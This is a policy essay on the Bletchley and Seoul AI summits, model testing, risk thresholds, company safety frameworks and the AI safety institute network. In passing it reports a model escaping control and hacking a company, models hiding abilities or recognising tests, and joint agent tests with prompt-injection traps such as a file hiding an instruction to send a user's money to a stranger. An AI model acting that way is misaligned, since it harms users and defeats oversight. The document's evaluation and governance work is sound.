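Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day and attended the summit on the second. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats, but that the harms AI was already causing were too. Her examples, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), were an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not "existential" for the people concerned, and wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

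She also announced a US AI Safety Institute, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the institute would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarks, privacy and discrimination by algorithms. Ten foundations had together committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, and 31 countries, not including China, had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI.

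Britain included everyday harms in its idea of safety. Clifford told MPs that bias was a safety risk, and one of the summit's sessions opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. But he said the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. He called it "semantics" whether the model's class bias was a safety question, whereas for Harris it clearly was one.

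The two governments also planned to deal with these harms differently. Harris wanted new laws, and her institute would advise regulators on discrimination. Emran Mian, a senior official in Britain's technology department, told the committee that regulators would use their existing powers to handle such matters, and that it was too early to say whether the British institute would guide the regulators.

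The breadth of "safety" matters for any international design, because inspectors looking for bioweapons risks need different skills, and far more secrecy, than inspectors looking for biased tenant screening. Clifford named this breadth as one of the big questions the summit left open. The others were whether companies should be free to release powerful models openly, and what place countries without leading AI companies should have.

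### Criticisms and the organisers' reply

The most common criticism was that Britain had chosen too narrow a subject. Experts quoted before the summit in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* thought the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to present harms. Sebastián Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher, thought neither the participants nor the concerns were truly global (Lehuedé). The final text partly addresses these criticisms, since it covers present harms and has signatories from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the practical work of the second day still focused on frontier AI.

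City A.M. reported that other critics worried large technology companies would use their invitations to gain influence. Mian replied that the government was hiring its own experts so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". This partly answers the concern, but the government still needed the companies' consent to test anything, which gave them a good deal of control over the terms.

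The organisers conceded that nothing in the declaration was binding. When Dawn Butler, another member of the committee, asked about it, Clifford replied, "It is not a treaty." David Meyer, a journalist at Fortune, had taken a similar view on the day of the declaration in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023).

The declaration's defenders argued that a shared description of the risk had to come first. Clifford added that the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China. This is reasonable for the declaration, since governments took the same approach with the ozone treaties. It is less convincing for the testing plan, which was still vague even though China did not take part and the participants were close partners.

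### What became of the testing plan

Sunak described a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to such tests for their next generation of models.

The text of the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. Governments "plan" to invest in their own ability to test models and will "work towards" shared methods. Tests should take place before and after release, but the text sets no minimum testing time and does not require companies to hand over models. Clifford acknowledged that the parties could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

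Much depended on separate contracts with AI companies. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models, though it was unclear what this covered, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). In November officials were still negotiating the details. They wanted to test each model in the form the public would use, without the companies keeping the testers' questions. They were not asking for the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

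In February 2024 the British institute reported that it had begun testing models before release (Politico, *Rishi bides his time on AI*, 2024). That month several companies were pressing it to explain how long tests would take and what would happen if it found a danger. Nothing prevented a company from releasing a model that the testers considered risky, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

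That spring, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Anthropic had already released its Claude 3 models. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that as an American company it should have to comply only with American rules.

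The Center for AI Safety took this as a sign that companies will not keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests. Readers of its newsletter objected that nobody could find the promise. One concluded that the companies had probably broken the spirit of an informal agreement but not a specific written commitment. This seems right, given the text. Politico's account may also have been incomplete, since companies and testers usually keep work on unreleased models secret.

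Access later improved. In 2025 OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-5 before release, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure (CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*).

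The testing was real and useful, at least for Britain. But Anthropic chose who would get access to the model, and apparently none of the nine other non-US governments that had joined the 2023 plan (counting the EU as one) received it.

### The four-part test

The declaration names the states that endorsed it, but it fails the other three parts of the test because it gives them no specific duty, nobody checks what they do, and a state that ignores it faces no consequence.

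The testing plan is somewhat better because it names the governments and companies involved and describes an activity that someone could observe, testing the next generation of models. But it is not a working design either. Government institutes would examine the models, but nobody had the job of checking that companies provided them, and nothing would happen to a company that refused.

The declaration did come with some political will. Britain had budgeted £100 million for its institute over two financial years, and Mian said the government would keep up that level of funding to the end of the decade. Unlike signing the declaration, paying for the body that does the checking counts as accepting a burden by the standard set earlier.

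According to the chair's summary, participants at the summit discussed measures that the declaration left out. Several said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments might treat certain models as dangerous until developers proved them safe, with "gates" that a model would have to pass before release. Another suggestion was that testing should start early in a training run. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

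## The Seoul promises on risk thresholds and company safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers said they would try to identify risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which a developer or government has to act. Sixteen AI companies said they would set thresholds for their own models and withhold any model they could not keep below those thresholds. Both promises were due by the French summit in February 2025. By then, ten of the sixteen companies had kept their promise at least in part. The governments had not published a common threshold, and none seems to have appeared since.

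### What the ministers agreed to do

On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration (2024) at a video session. The declaration was mostly general, with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which contained the pledge on thresholds. The signatories were the Bletchley group plus Mexico and New Zealand, but without Brazil, Ireland and China.

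Chinese representatives joined the day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But China was not part of the agreement, the regulatory news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Any threshold would have started without China, as the testing plan at Bletchley did.

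The ministers named two dangers as potentially severe. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This is much plainer than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control". The list leaves out cyberattacks, which had especially concerned the Bletchley signatories, and help for a government's own weapons programme.

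The pledge was tentative. The ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and that they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. A government could have kept this promise by circulating a discussion paper. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the pledge more firmly, saying that countries would collaborate to set the thresholds, but nobody specified what would happen when a model crossed one.

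### The work on thresholds

The British AI Safety Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, did much of the work that followed, with help from academic researchers.

Anyone setting a risk threshold first had to decide what it should measure. Training compute is easy to count but a poor proxy for danger. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but measuring it requires someone to design tests. Another option is the probability of harm, which aviation regulators use. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can use such a threshold only if it can estimate the probability reliably.

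The OECD and its partners surveyed experts about thresholds for advanced AI systems in September and October 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

They agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (an average of 1.56) and that governments should be able to enforce it (1.46). They strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold or how many tiers there should be. They thought a company should report crossing a threshold, but did not agree on what else it should do. Training compute divided them more than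 any other subject.

Private-sector respondents were less supportive of thresholds that would trigger outside involvement. They gave an average score of −0.17 to using training compute to select systems for closer scrutiny, compared with 0.79 among other respondents. They gave 0.5 to notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among the others. These figures are rough because only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, but they suggest that companies would have resisted some of the more useful designs.

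The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Members of an OECD expert group raised that question in November 2024, when they saw the early results. According to the OECD (2025), they thought a threshold made sense where risk rises sharply past some point, as it does with the speed of a car, but might not suit other cases. Some also distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can try to measure, from the level society should accept, which is a value judgement. A survey of experts can inform that judgement, but only governments could have made it for the 27 countries.

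The same month, the UK AI Safety Institute and GovAI held a conference near San Francisco for about 100 invited experts. It covered the companies' own safety frameworks, not a common risk threshold.

The last event before the deadline was a two-hour session on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) programme lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the British institute, among others, including specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace. Some participants doubted that AI could borrow aviation's methods, because frontier models are new, have little accident history and can do too many different things. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds. The OECD's account of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, including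 how to measure each kind of threshold, how to build consensus, and what to do when a model crosses one.

The ministers had taken on roughly those questions eight months earlier. When Schuett and colleagues published their results in August 2025, they still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

Governments did have thresholds of another kind, such as the American reporting rule for training runs above 10^26 operations. Crossing such a threshold marks a model for attention but does not mean that its risks are severe. Private groups have gone further. In August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on a risk monitor run by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, but this did not require any government to act.

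### What the companies promised

The companies' text was more demanding. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, explain how it chose them and give examples;
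- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights from theft;
- say what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
- assign staff and resources to all this, and keep improving its methods;
- tell the public how it was carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders played, if any.

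Each company was to publish a safety framework by the French summit showing how it had kept these promises. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds to them.

The promise to withhold a model is probably the strongest that companies made at any of the summits. The company itself sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It may also keep information secret if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive material.

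The commitments allowed for a government threshold. Companies were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and their thresholds were supposed to match any relevant international agreements those governments had joined. If the ministers had agreed on a threshold for help with biological weapons, sixteen companies would already have, in effect, promised to respect it. Instead, the companies had to write their frameworks without one.

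Several supporters saw the commitments as a first step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought they could help form a basis for national regulation. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, wanted thresholds that would work across companies and countries.

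### Who published a framework

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty companies.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Meta and xAI were among those that had missed some part of the commitments.

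By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had a safety framework. The table follows the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
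| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Magic and Nvidia signed late, so ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework. The same number had complied at least partly by the deadline, which suggests that the companies that missed it felt little pressure to catch up. Mistral, the leading French developer, was among those companies, although France hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

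Counting Nvidia's safety framework overstates how many frontier developers have one. Simkin, Pope and colleagues at Nvidia wrote in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) that the company was not developing any frontier models.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that some Chinese companies had adopted a domestic set of commitments very similar to the Seoul ones, including tests for severe threats and openness about what models can do. In September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. But without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what would make Zhipu hold a model back.

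### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed independent assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

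Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a high standard, which they call aspirational. A more useful comparison is the 51% that a framework would score if it combined the best existing answer to each question. A typical company could therefore do much better just by copying its competitors.

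Some of the criteria closely match the Seoul promises.

| Promise in Seoul | Finding across the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| Define intolerable risk | Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds; many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" |
| Take outside advice on thresholds | Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept |
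| Say how risks will stay below the threshold | No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse |
| Withhold a model if safeguards fail | Four companies scored 50%, the highest mark; most others scored 25% or less |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Only OpenAI and G42 described outside verification of safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional |

The assessment has limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document can score below a careless one with a good document. They checked whether a threshold existed but not whether it was set at the right level. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings change with the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a website that considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.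 The finding that thresholds are vague seems more reliable than the ranking, since the Midas Project independently reached the same view.

A company that controls its own risk thresholds can also remove them, as xAI did. The draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

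OpenAI and Anthropic had a different kind of exception, with clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, its own release would add little risk. This is sensible for one company, but it would let standards fall across the industry. A common threshold would remove much of the need for such clauses.

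Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored. It issued a third edition in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 later that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Frequent revision is reasonable when models change this quickly, and the Seoul text allows it, but regulators would find it hard to base a lasting rule on a document that the company can rewrite.

Companies do sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Mythos from the public. The Seoul commitments were meant to encourage this kind of decision, but they did not require any other company with a similar model to do the same.

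### Turning a company's threshold into a common rule

Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, has one of the more concrete thresholds. It concerns a model that could carry out a complete cyberattack, without human help, on a large company's network with up-to-date software and strong login protection. The attack might involve breaking in, finding valuable data and getting it out. It would have to cost significantly less than hiring criminals, or take only a short time. Meta's example of the ability involved is reliable success at complex hacking exercises at a professional level.

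Cyberattacks are a good example, though they were not on the ministers' list, because testers can stage one safely on a closed network. Two competent testers could still disagree about whether a model had crossed Meta's threshold. To turn the threshold into a common rule, a government would need to specify a test, a pass mark, a tester and a consequence. The figures that follow are only illustrations.

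The test might use ten replica company networks that the developer has never seen. Each attempt could be limited to 72 hours and $10,000 of computing, replacing Meta's terms "short" and "significantly less" with numbers. Testers would first try the model with its safeguards off, because the ministers were asking how severe a risk would be without them. They would also have to give the model good tools and look for signs that it was hiding its abilities, because otherwise a low score could understate what it can do.

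Suppose a model passes if attacks on it succeed less than 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, testers would need 59 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, because a model with a 5% rate has a 0.95^59 chance, or just under 5%, of producing that many failures in a row. With a single success, they would need 93 attempts in total. For a pass mark of 1%, they would need 299 straight failures, and at $10,000 per attempt the cost would rise from about $590,000 to $3 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a small country's institute would struggle to pay it for every new model.

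The government would also have to remove the condition in Meta's framework that limits its coverage to models that "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this condition excludes a model if another company has already released one with the same ability. A common rule needs a standard that does not depend on which company was first.

Meta decides under its own framework whether its model has crossed the threshold. A government could instead assign that decision to its AI safety institute or to an approved private laboratory. Either would need guaranteed access to the model before release, and would have to keep the test networks secret so that no developer could train a model on them. An international rule would also require other countries to accept the results, and the United States and China would be reluctant to accept results from each other's tests.

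A failed test need not lead to a ban, because the developer could switch the safeguards on and test the model again, this time against people trying to get round them. Stelling and colleagues' example of a measurable standard is that fewer than 1% of these attempts succeed. This option would require the developer to keep the model's weights private, because anyone who can download them can remove the safeguards. If a company released the model anyway, the government could fine it or order it to withdraw the product. An international agreement would also need a way to deal with a government that let its own company off.

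Most of this is ordinary regulatory work that a competent agency could draft in months. The difficult decisions are political. Someone has to choose between 5% and 1% and defend that choice to a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model that failed.

### Unfinished work or postponed decisions

There is a good case that the threshold plan was still being developed when its sponsors abandoned it. The ministers had named two dangers and set a date. Companies had promised to follow international agreements on thresholds, and their own frameworks were converging on similar risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting on their own. Researchers had begun to work out where experts agreed. Then the Paris programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks, as Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in *We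 Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The threshold session was a side event. Eight and a half months was also a very short time to settle something this technical, and the expert survey did not begin until nearly four months in.

The opposing argument is that governments had put off every question they might have disagreed on. In Seoul they asked only for proposals, and did not decide what to measure, where to set the thresholds, who would test models or what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. Most of the known work afterwards was surveys, consultations and conferences, and there is no sign that any government proposed a draft threshold to the others. Basic questions were still open in February 2025, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

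The second argument is stronger. A change of sponsors in 2025 can explain why nobody finished the work, but not why there was no draft by the deadline, since the United States was still a supporter for most of that period. The governments that made the pledge also committed themselves to very little. They accepted no limit on their own companies, and the companies' promises did not oblige a government to enforce anything.

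Still, Seoul produced something to build on. The companies' commitments meet more of the four-part test than the ministers' pledge does. They name who is bound and contain at least one duty that outsiders could and did check, which was to publish a framework by a certain date. But they lack an official body to do the checking and a penalty for the companies that missed the deadline.

The EU and California have since set some requirements for company safety frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They add that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

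## The network of safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Two technical projects from the Bletchley and Seoul summits were still active in 2026, though the ministers' work on thresholds had lapsed. One is a network of government institutes that test AI models. The other is the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts review the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. By then, however, the network had dropped "safety" from its name and the United States had stopped backing the report.

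### What an institute does

An AI safety institute gives a government its own experts on advanced AI. TIME reported that other countries followed Britain and the United States in setting one up.

In a typical test, a developer gives the institute access to a model, often under a voluntary agreement. Staff give the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. They then check the transcripts for errors and report to the developer and officials.

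Most institutes, including the British and American ones, can only advise. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network and enforces the AI Act.

### Who joined

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the network at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was its first chair.

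The list is almost the same as the list of governments in the Bletchley testing plan, with Kenya in place of Germany and Italy. Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding document in Seoul, but the United States later confirmed Kenya as the last of the initial members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

China had attended Bletchley but was not a member of the network, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. The San Francisco meeting was open to some scientists from governments outside the network. In early 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. China has stayed out of the network, probably for the security reasons that had kept it out of the testing plan.

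The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and lists four areas of work: research on safety, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting the results, and including more countries. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

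At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, audio and text. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year.

### Three joint tests

The network published results from three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so the results are weak evidence of how safe the best models were.

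| Results published | Models | Tasks | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, Japan |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large | Hacking | United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Fraud and leaks by AI agents, in nine languages | Singapore |
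| July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Hacking by AI agents | United Kingdom |

The first test showed that competent testers can easily get different results. Three institutes gave Llama the same school maths problems. The American team measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporean team 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to differences in how each program extracted the final answer and how long the model's responses could be. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

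The reading test produced a wider gap, though not because of any error. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. Differences like these would make any common risk threshold hard to apply. If the threshold had been 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

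The second test examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The testers used about 700 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker but stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway.

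These findings are only indicative, because each language was tested in a single run with few human reviewers. The reviewers also found errors in the automatic grading, especially in Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). For the hacking tasks, the members agreed on instructions and software beforehand, which left them with much less to sort out afterwards than in the first test.

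The third test covered AI agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision. It was the largest of the three, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as posting a list of tweets that included a password, or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

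*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agents behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average for one model and 23% for the other. The failures include incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. In some of the harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it refused the request or could not work the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English broke down in execution. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may not match their behaviour in real use.

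The models used as graders disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. Institutes therefore still need people to read the transcripts, which is slow and expensive. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks that the agents failed, so the testers may have underestimated what the models could do.

American involvement declined over the series of tests. The US institute helped lead the first test and analyze the hacking results in the second, but did not take part in the third. The network still listed the United States as a member in July 2026.

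In 2026 the network turned to written guidance. By February its members agreed that a test should have a clear purpose, that others should be able to repeat it, and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not settled whether testers should start from a risk model, an account of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. This is a surprisingly basic question to leave open more than two years after Bletchley.

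The network completed its first guidance document in time for a July meeting in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises independent testers on how to choose tests, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. The first joint test had run into problems with comparability and performance, so the exercises did lead to practical advice. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

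### What changed with the names

All three bodies changed their names in 2025.

| Body | Earlier remit | Later remit |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, the security of AI systems, effects on society | Risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech |
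| US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025) | Dangerous capabilities; guidance on watermarks, privacy and discrimination | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; the AI of rival states; opposing burdensome foreign regulation |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, then International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Safety research, testing, interpreting results, including more countries | Measuring and evaluating advanced AI |

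**Britain narrowed its institute's remit but kept most of the work.** The demonstration of class bias at Bletchley would probably fall outside the new remit, but catastrophic risk was already the priority, so renaming the institute the AI Security Institute mostly made that official. The institute has not kept strictly to the narrower remit, since it has published a large study of how AI models persuade people. It also continues to test models for hacking ability, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

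In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, and £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American change went deeper, though people disagreed about it at the time. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute continuing its core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

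MacKenzie was right about the testing, at least at first. The old institute had already set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency to test models for national security risks. The new centre would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

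Carvao was right about the purpose. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He did not include loss of control among the risks he named. The centre also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The body that once chaired the network therefore has instructions to resist much of what an international agreement on frontier AI would involve. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five priorities: the spread of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

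The centre's funding stayed at $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The administration then asked to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has a bill that would make the centre permanent with $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He called the centre's work more urgent after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had escaped control and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

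Events at the centre in 2026 seem more damaging than the new name. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST in temporary charge (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. By November it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

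When the network changed its name, its description of itself changed more than its work did. Britain became the coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented testing as a way to build trust in AI and so help businesses adopt it. The description no longer mentions research on making AI safer, but the joint tests had always been mainly about methods. The neutral name may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

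### How experts write the report

Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The UK government commissioned the second edition, and the AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

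Independent experts write the report and have full discretion over its content. Governments and international organisations each nominate one person to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the IPCC, the climate panel, line by line. No government can weaken a passage of the AI report the way someone weakened the Bletchley Declaration's wording on loss of control, but no government has committed itself to the report's findings either.

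The report makes no policy recommendations, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy noted. Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion without trying to settle on one view. In January 2025, for example, it reported that some experts thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This approach is honest and probably the only way to get so many experts to work on one text. It is less helpful to a minister who has to make a decision, since almost any policy is consistent with one of the three views.

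### From the first edition to the second

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report was more worrying overall than the first. It found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing risk were improving but still insufficient.

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
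| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities; experts disagree widely about the next several years | Current systems still lack them but are better at working autonomously, and models more often recognise when someone is testing them |
| Biological misuse | Models give some help with known weapons, but making one still takes a lot of expertise and resources | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices |
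| Cyberattack | Models manage tasks of low and medium difficulty, and state-backed groups are exploring their use | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI in their operations |

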